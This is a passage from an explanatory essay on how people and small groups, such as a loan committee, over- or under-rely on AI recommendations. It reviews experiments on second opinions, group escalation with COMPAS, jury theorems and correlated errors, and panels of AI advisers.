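After 100 cases, nearly everyone who uses either model will have seen it fail, so the chair learns almost nothing from a colleague's remark that it failed. A chair who treats the remark like a failure seen at first hand will still divide the odds by six. If three colleagues each mention the same bad loan and the chair counts three separate failures, the chair will divide the odds by 216.

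The analyst's silence about failures is also evidence about the system. If the analyst would certainly have mentioned any failure and has mentioned none after ten cases, the odds in favor of the better model should rise by a factor of about 21. But people rarely notice that a colleague has not complained.

The finding about word of mouth between teams is more worrying than the finding about distrust within them. People who work with a system know roughly how often it succeeds and may be right to take its failures seriously, but those who hear about it from another team may know only that it failed. A committee could correct for this by asking how many cases a complaint is based on, or by keeping a shared record of successes and failures.

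### Second opinions shown beside the output

A colleague can lower trust in an AI system's output just by reaching a different answer. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, in three experiments with online workers. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right on 15.

The second opinions came from 34 other workers, who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. Lu and colleagues picked three workers who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time and three who agreed least. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a control group saw only the AI's answer. For every review, the other groups also saw the opinion of a peer from one of the three sets.

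Second opinions made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Even with the peers who agreed with the AI most, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group, even though the fall in over-reliance was twice the rise in under-reliance, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, then the change in the participants' accuracy is

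0.12 × (1 − a) − 0.06 × a

At a = 0.75 this is a loss of about 1.5 percentage points. The two effects balance when a is about two thirds, so if people react this way, second opinions would help users of an AI below that level and harm users of one above it. People might react differently to an AI of another quality, so the break-even point is only a rough guide.

Participants followed the AI significantly less when a peer disagreed with it, but a peer's agreement did not make them follow it more than they would have without a second opinion. This resembles the pattern in the linked teams, where distrust spread more easily than trust.

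Whether a peer's disagreement justified this response depends on how often the AI was wrong when that peer disagreed with it. We can calculate this from the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report. The last column of the table comes from their regression and applies to a typical participant and review. The corresponding figure without a second opinion is 87%.

| Peers | Agreed with the AI | Were right | AI was right when they disagreed | Participants still followed the AI when it was right and the peer disagreed |
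|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 73% | 72% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 74% | 73% |

When a high-agreement peer disagreed with the AI, the chance that the AI was right fell from 75% to 57%, but when a low-agreement peer disagreed, it fell only to 74%. Low-agreement peers were wrong more than half the time and disagreed with the AI almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Participants still followed a correct AI much less after either kind of disagreement. They had little way to tell good peers from bad ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the rate of agreement as a rough gauge of the AI's accuracy, which would spare them from deciding who was right about each review.

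In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues used the same peers' judgments but told some participants that these came from another AI model. The label did not significantly change reliance. Participants seem to have responded to the disagreement and hardly to its source. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than the control group.

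These results may not hold for a committee. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, so the 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words, but the median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds. Reading every review in that time would require a speed of more than 1,900 words a minute, so most participants must have skimmed the reviews or skipped them. People who have hardly looked at a case can judge it by little except whether their advisers agree. A credit analyst who has read the applicant's file can weigh a colleague's objection against it and ask the colleague to explain.

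### Second opinions on request

If the harm comes from seeing disagreement when the AI is right, people might do better by asking for a second opinion only when they doubt its answer. In the third experiment, 336 new participants either saw the AI's answer alone or could also click a button to see a peer's opinion.

Across all participants, having a button for requesting a peer's opinion significantly increased under-reliance on the AI, did not significantly reduce over-reliance and left accuracy about the same. Most participants never used the button; only 31 with high-agreement peers and 44 with low-agreement peers asked for an opinion at least once. Those who did were not much more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. With high-agreement peers, they asked on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

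An exploratory analysis compared the people who did ask with control participants of similar age, education and other characteristics, and found a more hopeful result. Among the 31 who had high-agreement peers, over-reliance was 47%, against 61% for their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for their matches, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 44 with low-agreement peers, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, as it had when the opinions were always visible.

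This comparison cannot show that asking for a second opinion caused the improvement. People who ask may be more careful than others of the same age and education, and nobody knows which control participants would have clicked the button if they had had it. In the high-agreement group, under-reliance rose overall even though two thirds of the members never saw a second opinion. If it did not rise among those who asked, it must have risen among those who saw only the button. Perhaps seeing the button made them think the AI needed checking, or perhaps the groups differed by chance.

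For a loan committee, the experiment somewhat supports letting the chair call for a second reader on doubtful files instead of assigning one to every file. It more strongly supports choosing that reader well. A colleague who often disagrees with the model is useful if she tends to disagree on the files it gets wrong, and the number of disagreements alone does not show whether she does.

### Colleagues who agree with the system

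The peers in the film-review experiments had never seen the AI's answers, so their agreement with it was independent. Committee members usually see the AI's output before they vote, so they may suspect that a colleague who agrees with it has copied it.

*Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this suspicion. In three experiments, participants judged whether health news headlines were true or false. They could see the judgments of three, five or seven earlier participants, plus one that the researchers had invented and attributed to an expert. Some participants also saw an AI's verdict on the headline, as had the earlier participants whose judgments they read. The AI was always right in the first two experiments, and right either 80% or 55% of the time in the third.

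When most of the earlier participants were right, the next participant was more likely to be right. In all three experiments, this benefit was smaller when those peers agreed with the AI, but their influence did not change significantly when they disagreed with it. Lu and colleagues suggest that people discounted their peers because they knew the AI might have swayed those peers.

The researchers did not ask participants for their reasons, and suspicion that others had copied the AI is only one possible explanation. People who have a correct verdict from the AI may have less use for anyone else's. That would explain the smaller benefit, but it doesn't so easily explain why peers who disagreed with the AI kept their influence. The evidence on correct peers who disagreed comes entirely from the third experiment, however, because peers can be right and disagree with the AI only when the AI is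 wrong. The results for experts are mixed too. Agreement with the AI reduced the influence of experts whose qualifications the researchers said they had verified, but not of experts who merely claimed to be qualified. If people were discounting those who might have copied the AI, it is hard to see why they would suspect the verified experts more.

If participants did suspect their peers of following the AI, they were right. A correct verdict from the AI made the earlier participants more accurate and an incorrect one made them less accurate, so it was reasonable to give their answers somewhat less weight.

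But participants were much less careful about the AI itself. In the third experiment, an incorrect verdict from the AI cut the odds that a participant judged the headline correctly to about a third of what they were without the AI. A correct expert raised the odds by only about a third. People gave less weight to peers who agreed with the AI, yet still followed the AI when it was wrong. A committee chair could likewise dismiss the analyst's vote as merely repeating the loan model's verdict, then vote with the model anyway.

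In the film-review experiments, too, participants relied on the AI no more when a peer agreed with it, although those peers could not have copied it. This suggests a further problem, which is that a group may discount independent agreement. Suppose an analyst reads a file, concludes that the applicant will default, and only then sees that the model predicts the same. Her judgment is a second piece of evidence for the committee. If the chair assumes that she followed the model, the committee loses that evidence, and she may learn that her judgment is noticed only when she disagrees.

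## Whether groups follow AI recommendations more than individuals do

A group may rely on an AI system less than its members would alone if they discount one another's views. Discussion can also lead to escalation, a rise in the group's trust or reliance beyond what its members would show alone, without new evidence about the system.

The last condition matters because members can learn from one another. Suppose again that the loan model is equally likely to be 95% or 70% accurate. Each of the three committee members has seen it make five predictions, all correct, which should raise the probability that it is 95% accurate from 50% to 82%. If these were 15 different predictions, each member should raise the figure to 99% once they share what they saw. The committee is then right to trust the model more than any member did alone, because each member has learnt of ten new cases. But if all three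 watched the same five predictions, they have no new cases to share, so the figure should stay at 82% and raising it to 99% would be escalation.

### The COMPAS experiment

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to individuals and to small groups. Online workers read profiles of real criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, such as the defendant's age, race, earlier crimes and current charge. Beside the profile, workers saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that several US states have used.

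All 326 participants first judged eight practice cases alone, with the COMPAS prediction shown, and learnt the outcome of each. COMPAS was right on five of the eight, and the average participant was right about as often (63%). Then 93 participants judged six more cases alone and the other 233 judged them in 92 groups, all without feedback. Group members talked in a text chat and could move on only when they had all selected the same answer.

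| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the output | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in reliance were all statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. In a separate pilot study, people who did not see the COMPAS prediction matched it in 42% of cases, so seeing the prediction seems to have raised agreement by about 18 percentage points, and working in a group by another 13.

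This fits the definition of escalation. Everyone had practised on the same cases, so group members had no separate experience of COMPAS to pool, and they learnt nothing about its accuracy during the six cases that counted. But the escalation was in reliance, and Chiang and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted COMPAS, so the groups may have followed it more without trusting it more.

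COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the 30 cases from which the researchers drew the six, which is little better than a coin toss. This is why the extra reliance made so little difference to accuracy. If a is the system's accuracy, moving from the individuals' rates to the groups' rates changes accuracy by

0.13 × a − 0.15 × (1 − a)

At a = 0.567 the gain is about one percentage point. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would gain about ten points, and with one that was right 40% of the time they would lose about four. Escalation can therefore help or harm, depending on the system's accuracy, which the group may not know.

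The groups were no better than individuals at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Individuals accepted 63% of the right outputs and 53% of the wrong ones, a gap of ten points. Groups accepted 76% of the right outputs and 68% of the wrong ones, a gap of eight points. Discussion seems to have made groups more likely to accept an output whether it was right or wrong.

### What the groups did with the output

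The chat logs suggest how COMPAS gained influence. In many groups, someone raised its prediction at the start, either by agreeing with it in the first message or by including it in a summary of the case. Some groups then focused on whether the prediction made sense. In others, members formed a view from the profile and cited COMPAS to support it. Some members repeated the prediction to remind the rest, and a few discussed how far to trust the program after its mistakes in practice. Other groups never mentioned COMPAS.

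Members also used the output to break ties. One group of three was discussing a man charged with stealing a car. One member thought he might reoffend but wasn't sure, and another thought he would not. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then offered to go along with the others.

Another group overruled COMPAS just as quickly. One member reported that it predicted reoffending and said the case could go either way. A second objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the other two came to agree. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups tend to follow the output when members' opinions are weak and divided, and to reject it confidently when one member strongly disagrees with it.

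The confidence ratings give this idea some support. When they overruled a wrong output, group members rated their confidence in the decision at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for individuals. The difference was barely significant, and Chiang and colleagues found no difference when people followed the output or overruled a correct one. Groups also overruled fewer of the wrong outputs than individuals did (32% against 47%), so the ones they did overrule may have been the more obvious mistakes.

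A better understanding of COMPAS does not explain why groups followed it more. Participants rated how strongly each of the eight facts influenced its predictions, and the researchers compared these ratings with how strongly each fact was actually related to the predictions. The average correlation was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, not a significant difference. Both figures are close to zero, so participants generally had little idea what drove the predictions.

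After revealing the outcomes at the end, the researchers asked participants to divide the credit or blame for each decision among everyone involved, including COMPAS. When a decision was wrong, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how they divided the blame. This counts against the idea that groups leaned on COMPAS to have something else to blame, although people may not admit to doing so. When a decision was right, group members gave COMPAS more credit than individuals did (0.96 of an equal share against 0.89) and gave themselves less (1.01 against 1.10). This result is less certain than its small p-values suggest, because the test treated more than 1,100 ratings as independent even though one person could supply several and teammates were rating the same decisions.

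The screen layout may also have contributed. Groups saw the COMPAS prediction twice, beside the profile and as the first message in their chat, while individuals saw it only beside the profile.

### Counting votes and breaking ties

A group can follow an output more often than its members would alone simply because of how it combines their votes. If three members vote independently, and each would follow a wrong output with probability p, a majority follows it with probability

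3p² − 2p³

If three people each independently followed the AI's recommendation 53% of the time, as individuals did, a majority of them would follow it 54.5% of the time. This is well below the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed in groups, so majority voting explains little of the rise.

But the researchers had planned for groups of three, and 43 of the 92 ended up with two members because someone dropped out or was inactive. A pair has no majority when it splits. If it always settles a split in favour of the output, it rejects the output only when both members do, so it follows a wrong output with probability

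1 − (1 − p)²

which is 78% at the same individual rate. The table applies both rules to the individuals' rates for wrong and right outputs, and then combines them in the proportions of the experiment.

| Who decides, and how | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs followed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 53% | 63% |
| Three people, by majority | 54.5% | 69% |
| Two people, with splits going to the output | 78% | 86% |
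| 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, on these rules | 65% | 77% |
| Groups in the experiment | 68% | 76% |

The last two rows are very close. Tie-breaking in the pairs could account for nearly all of the escalation, even if no member's opinion of COMPAS changed. The members would be letting the model decide ties, as the loan committee's standing rule does, but by choice.

The match may still be a coincidence. Chiang and colleagues did not report results for pairs and groups of three separately, or count how often anyone used COMPAS as a tiebreaker. The member who proposed following COMPAS was in a group of three, so pairs were not the only groups to use it this way.

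The calculation also treats every case as equally persuasive. Differences between cases can change the result, unlike differences between people, which average out if groups form at random. If about 70% of the wrong outputs each convinced three in four people, and the rest convinced nobody, individuals would still follow 53% of them overall, but a majority of three would follow almost 60%. No other pattern of differences between cases would produce a higher rate under majority voting. This is still below the observed 68%, but each observed rate has a sampling error of three or four points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

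The groups were also not formed entirely at random. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 were meant to join a group but waited too long for teammates. This probably had little effect, because the two sets of participants did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance on the practice cases.

Results from groups whose members think differently provide some evidence against the tie-breaking explanation. Before the experiment, participants judged eight cases without COMPAS, which showed how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each of them. Chiang and colleagues classed a group as highly diverse if every two members leaned in broadly opposite directions. Such groups should disagree more often, so if groups settled disagreements by following COMPAS, highly diverse groups should follow it more. The 13 highly diverse groups matched its output in 60% of decisions,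 compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. The highly diverse groups were not significantly more accurate.

The researchers warn against reading much into this comparison because there were only 13 diverse groups. It may also reflect group size. If people's leanings were spread evenly in all directions, half of all pairs would count as highly diverse, but only one in 16 groups of three would, because all three members would have to oppose one another. The diverse groups may therefore have been mostly pairs. If so, pairs that disagreed about defendants did not always settle the disagreement by following COMPAS, and something other than tie-breaking must explain part of the rise.

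### Logic puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues found in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* that groups were harder to mislead than individuals. Master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot that offered an answer and a rationale. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine. Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest in teams of four.

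Everyone had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. Students working alone then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to decide on a final answer. Some teams did the same, but talked during the two minutes. Other teams talked for a minute and agreed on an answer before they saw the chatbot's, then had another minute to decide on a final answer.

Team members were significantly less likely than individuals to give up a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Teams and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Teams that saw the chatbot's answer before talking finished with 79% of the puzzles right, and teams that talked first with 75%, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the chatbot. Although the chatbot misled team members less, they rated their trust in it higher at the end than individuals did, so their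 trust may have escalated.

The evidence comes from very few teams. Natali and colleagues report six, but their test statistics and the average make-up of the teams are consistent with seven. Of those seven, three saw the chatbot's answer before talking and four talked first.

Their measure is also narrower than the one in the COMPAS experiment. It counts only cases where someone started with the right answer and the chatbot then misled them, whereas over-reliance in the COMPAS experiment includes cases like file 10, where the committee and the model made the same mistake independently. For the teams that saw the chatbot's answer first, the starting answer was an average of four private answers, weighted by confidence. When that average was right, several members had usually reached the right answer on their own, so more people had to change their minds for a wrong output to mislead the team.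 Some of the teams' resistance may come from this pooling of first views.

In teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer, errors fell about twice as much after they saw it as after discussion alone. Across 76 attempts, the teams' combined private answers contained 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and seeing the chatbot's answer, with another minute to talk, reduced them to 19. These results don't support Natali and colleagues' conclusion that discussion with peers improves performance more than AI does.

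### An AI with a vote

*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) studied ten groups in which an AI was a voting member. In each group, two English teachers and an essay-scoring AI worked together to rank three student essays. Each member ranked the essays separately, presented their ranking, discussed the rankings for up to 15 minutes and voted. A trained model produced the scores, while a hidden researcher followed fixed rules to decide when the AI should speak.

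The teachers regarded the AI as a secondary member of the group. It couldn't follow a discussion or respond to a new argument, and 11 of the 20 teachers agreed that it worked like an assistant. Nine said they were confident in their own judgment and that the AI would not easily sway them.

Nine of the ten groups finished with the ranking that the AI had proposed at the start. Seven of the 11 teachers whose first ranking differed from the AI's adopted the AI's ranking. In seven groups, only one of the two teachers agreed with the AI at first. Five of the seven who disagreed changed to the AI's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. They often said that their colleague had persuaded them, but one recalled that she still disagreed after her colleague had spoken and began to doubt herself only when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's.

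Much of this influence came from the voting rule. The AI had one of the three votes, so its ranking won if at least one teacher shared it, and the formula for a pair that sides with the AI when its members disagree applies here too. Zheng and colleagues' figures imply that at least one teacher agreed with the AI's ranking in eight of the ten groups before discussion began, so an immediate vote would have produced that ranking in those eight. After discussion, nine groups chose it.

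These groups therefore do not show that people follow an AI less when they regard it as secondary. They also do not show escalation, because no teachers ranked the essays alone with the AI's help. The experiment cannot show whether the groups relied on the AI too much, because the essays had no correct ranking.

### Uncertain routes

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, found lower agreement with an AI when a task was more uncertain. The opposite might be expected if groups turn to the AI when they cannot agree. The researchers asked 128 pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes in each of three tasks. The members of each pair chose alone, shared their choices, saw the AI's advice and then agreed on a final answer. The AI was right on two of the three tasks.

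In some conditions the pairs knew facts such as the traffic and the weather exactly, and in others they had only ranges or probabilities. Pairs agreed with the AI's advice 65% of the time when uncertainty was low and 43% when it was high. Complexity, which the researchers varied by giving pairs either four or eight constraints, did not significantly affect agreement.

Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of reliance here. Under low uncertainty, pairs were right 91% of the time. The AI was right 67% of the time, so a pair that always found the best route without help would agree with it 67% of the time. The pairs' 65% agreement rate may therefore show only that they were good at the task.

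The result under high uncertainty is more informative. Pairs were right on 51% of these tasks but would have been right on 67% if they had copied the AI every time. They followed its advice least in the conditions where it would have helped most, and they took longer to decide after seeing it. Two people who doubt the AI's choice among ten routes have nine alternatives, whereas a group deciding whether a defendant will reoffend has only one.

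Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not test individuals with AI advice, so their experiment cannot show whether pairs followed it more than people do alone. Their results do make it unlikely that uncertainty is enough to make every group rely on AI.

### A chatbot that knows more than any member

A group may have a good reason to follow an AI system if the system holds facts that the members have not put together. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues tested this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025) with a hidden profile, a task in which each member has only some of the facts and the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong choice. Students in 81 teams chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. No member could see this from their own facts.

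Twenty-five teams of three people worked without AI. Another 28 teams of three worked with a chatbot, based on the language model GPT-3.5, that had all 40 facts and recommended the best candidate. In the last 28 teams, two people worked with a chatbot that had only the facts a third member would have had and recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers did not tell teams how much information their chatbot had.

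Teams with the fully informed chatbot decided more accurately than teams without AI, and their decisions depended less on what members had preferred beforehand. Teams with the partly informed chatbot did no better than teams without AI. Eight of the 28 teams with the partly informed chatbot chose the best candidate, compared with seven of the 25 without AI. In each of those eight teams, at least one member had preferred that candidate before the discussion.

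Zercher and colleagues also found that teams trusted the fully informed chatbot and were more suspicious of the partly informed one. One likely reason is that someone in the team also knew each fact the fully informed chatbot gave and could confirm it. The partly informed chatbot gave some true facts that nobody else had, so nobody could check them. When members confirm a system's facts, they learn something about its reliability, so a resulting rise in trust is not escalation. But relying on members to confirm facts can also lead a team to doubt a true fact because only the system has it.

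The partly informed chatbot joined teams of two, so its results also reflect having one fewer person in the discussion. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model might generate more convincing arguments for a wrong candidate or make the limits of its information clearer.

### Why the results differ

Only two of these five experiments compared groups with individuals who had the same AI help. The other three show what groups do with an AI system, but not whether individuals would have acted differently.

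| Experiment | Task | Private view before the output? | How the group decided | Compared with individuals using AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Predicting reoffending | No | All members had to choose the same answer | Yes, groups relied more |
| Natali and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Yes | One team answer within a time limit | Yes, groups were misled less |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ranking essays | Yes | Majority vote that included the AI | No |
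| Salimzadeh and Gadiraju | Choosing a route | Yes | Agreement between two people | No |
| Zercher and colleagues | Choosing a pilot | Yes | Agreement after discussion | No |

One likely reason the first two studies conflict is that people can prove the answer to a logic puzzle. A member who has solved it can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. The chatbot also gave a rationale that members could check for mistakes, while COMPAS gave only a prediction.

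However, teams did not always accept an answer that a member could prove. If each member of a team of four could independently solve 40% of the puzzles, a figure chosen for illustration, at least one of them would solve 87%. The teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer got only 58% right after their discussion. People tend to get stuck on the same puzzles, which would lower the 87%, but the gap suggests that some members either failed to convince the others in a minute or did not try.

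When people see the output may matter as much. Natali and colleagues' students had already committed to an answer, so they had something to defend. In the COMPAS experiment, people saw the prediction and the profile together, and many groups began by discussing the prediction. Consistent with this explanation, the puzzle teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer relied on it less than the others, but with only seven teams, that difference could easily be chance. Since the two experiments differ in both timing and provability, they cannot show which matters more.

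Feedback is a less promising explanation. The COMPAS participants had seen the program fail on three of eight practice cases, which should have made them cautious. The students on the puzzle teams had no practice cases, and the chatbot's first nine answers were all correct. If feedback had been the main influence, the puzzle teams should have been the ones that relied too much.

The AI's official role does not explain the difference either, because it was an adviser in both experiments. What happens when members disagree seems to matter more. Groups in the COMPAS experiment could let the adviser decide by agreeing to follow it, and the essay-scoring AI had a decisive vote in groups that thought of it as an assistant.

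A loan committee resembles the COMPAS groups more than the puzzle teams, because nobody can prove that an applicant will repay. Chiang and colleagues suggest that their results may carry over to loan approvals, but their participants were anonymous strangers who knew little about the subject and worked together once. The analyst and the data scientist know their work and each other, and are more likely to have the strong opinions that led some groups to overrule COMPAS. The risk of deferring to the model is greatest when the chair has no view of a file and the other two disagree, because the committee is then effectively a pair and the model's output is the easiest way to settle the matter.

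## How much agreement within the group proves

When all three members of the loan committee vote to refuse an applicant, their votes are three separate findings that the applicant is a bad risk only if they judged the file independently. If the analyst and the data scientist both adopted the model's prediction and the chair went along with them, the committee has counted one piece of evidence three times.

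### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about how often a majority is right. In the modern statement given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, under two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
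- Independence: whether one voter is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100%. If each of the loan committee's three members is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, by the same formula (3p² − 2p³). The majority would be right 83.7% of the time with five such members and 92.2% with eleven.

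The size of the majority matters too. If three independent members are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 93% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right only as often as a single member, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the other two.

### When members copy the system

Suppose the loan model is also right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent of the members' errors. Each member adopts the model's output on a random half of the files, chosen separately for each member, instead of judging those files. Each member is still right 70% of the time, so auditing individual records would reveal no problem. But the majority is now right only 74.2% of the time.

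On half the files, at least two of the three members copy the model's output, just as three tossed coins show at least two heads half the time. The majority vote on those files is the model's output, which is right 70% of the time. On the other files at most one member copies, so the committee still combines three independent judgments and is right 78.4% of the time. Across all files, the committee is right 74.2% of the time.

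| How members judge | Each member right | Majority right | All three wrong | Vote is unanimous | Unanimous vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 78.4% | 2.7% | 37% | 93% |
| Copying a 70% accurate system half the time | 70% | 74.2% | 8.5% | 53% | 84% |
| Copying a 90% accurate system half the time | 80% | 87.4% | 3.1% | 59% | 95% |

With the 70% accurate system, copying removes half of what the committee gained by having three members instead of one. The larger danger is that unanimous votes become more common but less reliable, and unanimous errors roughly triple. A chair who reopens only the files on which members disagree would miss all of these errors.

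Copying the 90% accurate system raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to about 87%, which is still below the system's own 90%. Members who cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones would do better to follow it on every file. They could beat it only if they knew where it fails, as with the self-employed applicants in the ten loan files.

Adding members does not solve the problem. *Odds Law* (2026) includes a theorem on voters who are independent except for some shared cause. As more of them vote, the majority's long-run error rate cannot fall below the probability that the shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. When the 70% accurate model is wrong, a member who copies it half the time is right only 35% of the time, so a very large committee of such members would be wrong on the 30% of files where the model is wrong. The committee's accuracy would peak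 at 75.2% with five members and then fall towards 70%. If members copied the model on fewer than two files in seven, each would still be right more than half the time when the model was wrong, and a large enough committee would overcome the model's errors.

### Shared evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes that do not influence each other can still have common causes, such as the same documents, the same training or a hot room. A secret ballot at a bank would therefore stop members from copying one another but might not make their votes independent. People who never discuss a case may also have asked the same AI system about it, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes as a new form of social influence.

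Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If one loan file in ten contained a forged payslip good enough to deceive any careful reader, a committee of a thousand careful readers would be right on about 90% of files. If the AI model's prediction used the income on the same payslip, its agreement would add nothing on the forged files.

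Members' errors may be less dependent on one another in real groups than in the invented committee. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines 1,894 people in 281 teams from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. Two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. For three forecasters, the ratio was 1.21. In the invented committee with the 70% accurate system, copying makes two members wrong together 1.6 times as often as independent members would be, and all three wrong together 3.1 times as often.

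Forecasters who had the same training but were on different teams were no more likely to make the same errors as each other than those with different training. So sharing information seems to have mattered more than sharing a method. But team membership may not have been random, and people who joined the same team may have been alike to begin with.

### Reports counted twice

Members can also double count what they tell one another about the system. Suppose again that the loan model is equally likely to be 95% or 70% accurate. The data scientist sees it make five correct predictions, which should raise her probability that it is 95% accurate to 82%. She tells the analyst, the analyst tells the chair, and a month later the chair remarks to the data scientist that the model seems to be doing well. If she assumes the chair saw five other correct predictions, she will raise that probability to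 more than 95%, although the committee has seen only five predictions.

The TIP update rule, as stated in *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), allows this kind of double counting. Suppose the chair has 6 units of good experience with the model and 4 of bad, while the analyst has 9 and 1. Neither sees the model at work again, but every week they tell each other their mean trust in it and update as before, with trust in each other set at 0.8 and gains at 2.

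| Exchanges | Chair's trust | Analyst's trust | Units of experience held by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 11.7 |
| Many | 0.69 | 0.69 | 13.0 |

The chair's good experience rises to match the analyst's 9 units, and the analyst's bad experience rises to match the chair's 4. Their views converge on 9/13, or 0.69. Both views also become harder to change, because each is now based on 13 units of experience instead of 10. One more unit of bad experience would lower a mean of 0.69 by 0.049, compared with 0.063 if the mean were based on 10 units.

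In this example the hardening stops when the two agree exactly. But real ratings vary by chance, and each chance difference between two ratings would add a little more experience, so the hardening would continue as long as people kept exchanging ratings. This follows from the equations, but Guo and colleagues did not test it. In their experiment, both people worked with a drone in every session, so they always had something new to report.

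TIP can also give a report too little weight. If the chair and the analyst had gained all their experience from different cases, they should add it together once. That would give 15 good units and 5 bad, a mean of 0.75. If the analyst's 0.90 came mostly from office talk that the chair had already heard, the chair's rating should hardly change. TIP gives 0.69 in both situations, because a rating by itself does not show where it came from.

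To prevent double counting, members would have to disclose the evidence for their ratings. Each would state how many of the model's predictions they had checked against the outcome, how many were right, and which files the predictions came from, so that the group could count a file once if two members had checked it. They would also separate what they had seen from what colleagues had told them, and name the colleagues. At later meetings they would report only what they had seen since the last one. A member with nothing new could still repeat an opinion, but the others would know not to treat it as new evidence.

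### Panels of AI advisers

A committee could instead consult several AI systems, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The participants worked alone, so the results show how one person responds to a group of AI advisers, not how a group of people does.

Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, saw each AI's advice with a short written rationale, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

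In the main study, 260 participants had one, three or five advisers. Participants with three advisers were significantly more accurate than those with one in the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but not in the reoffending task. Those with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than those with one in any task. This doesn't show that five advisers are worse than three, since each condition had only about 30 people and the dating result for five narrowly missed significance.

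Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table gives the results for panels of three, limited to cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | Same: split panel | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Same: split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
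| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow the panel whether it was right or wrong, so it reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance. When one of the three advisers dissented, under-reliance rose and over-reliance fell. Participants' confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a split.

In panels of five, a single dissent reduced switching from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The fall in the income task was not significant. The dissent did not clearly protect people from errors. It did not significantly increase how often they kept a correct answer in any task, and in the reoffending task it reduced how often they switched to the majority's answer when it was correct, from 68% to 35%. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve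 accuracy in any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute people's response to unanimity partly to pressure to conform and partly to a reasonable inference that advisers who agree are probably right. Participants reported little pressure, with averages between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Whether advisers agreed depended on the case, not on random assignment. They probably agreed more often on easy cases, so some of the difference between unanimous and split panels may come from the difficulty of the cases.

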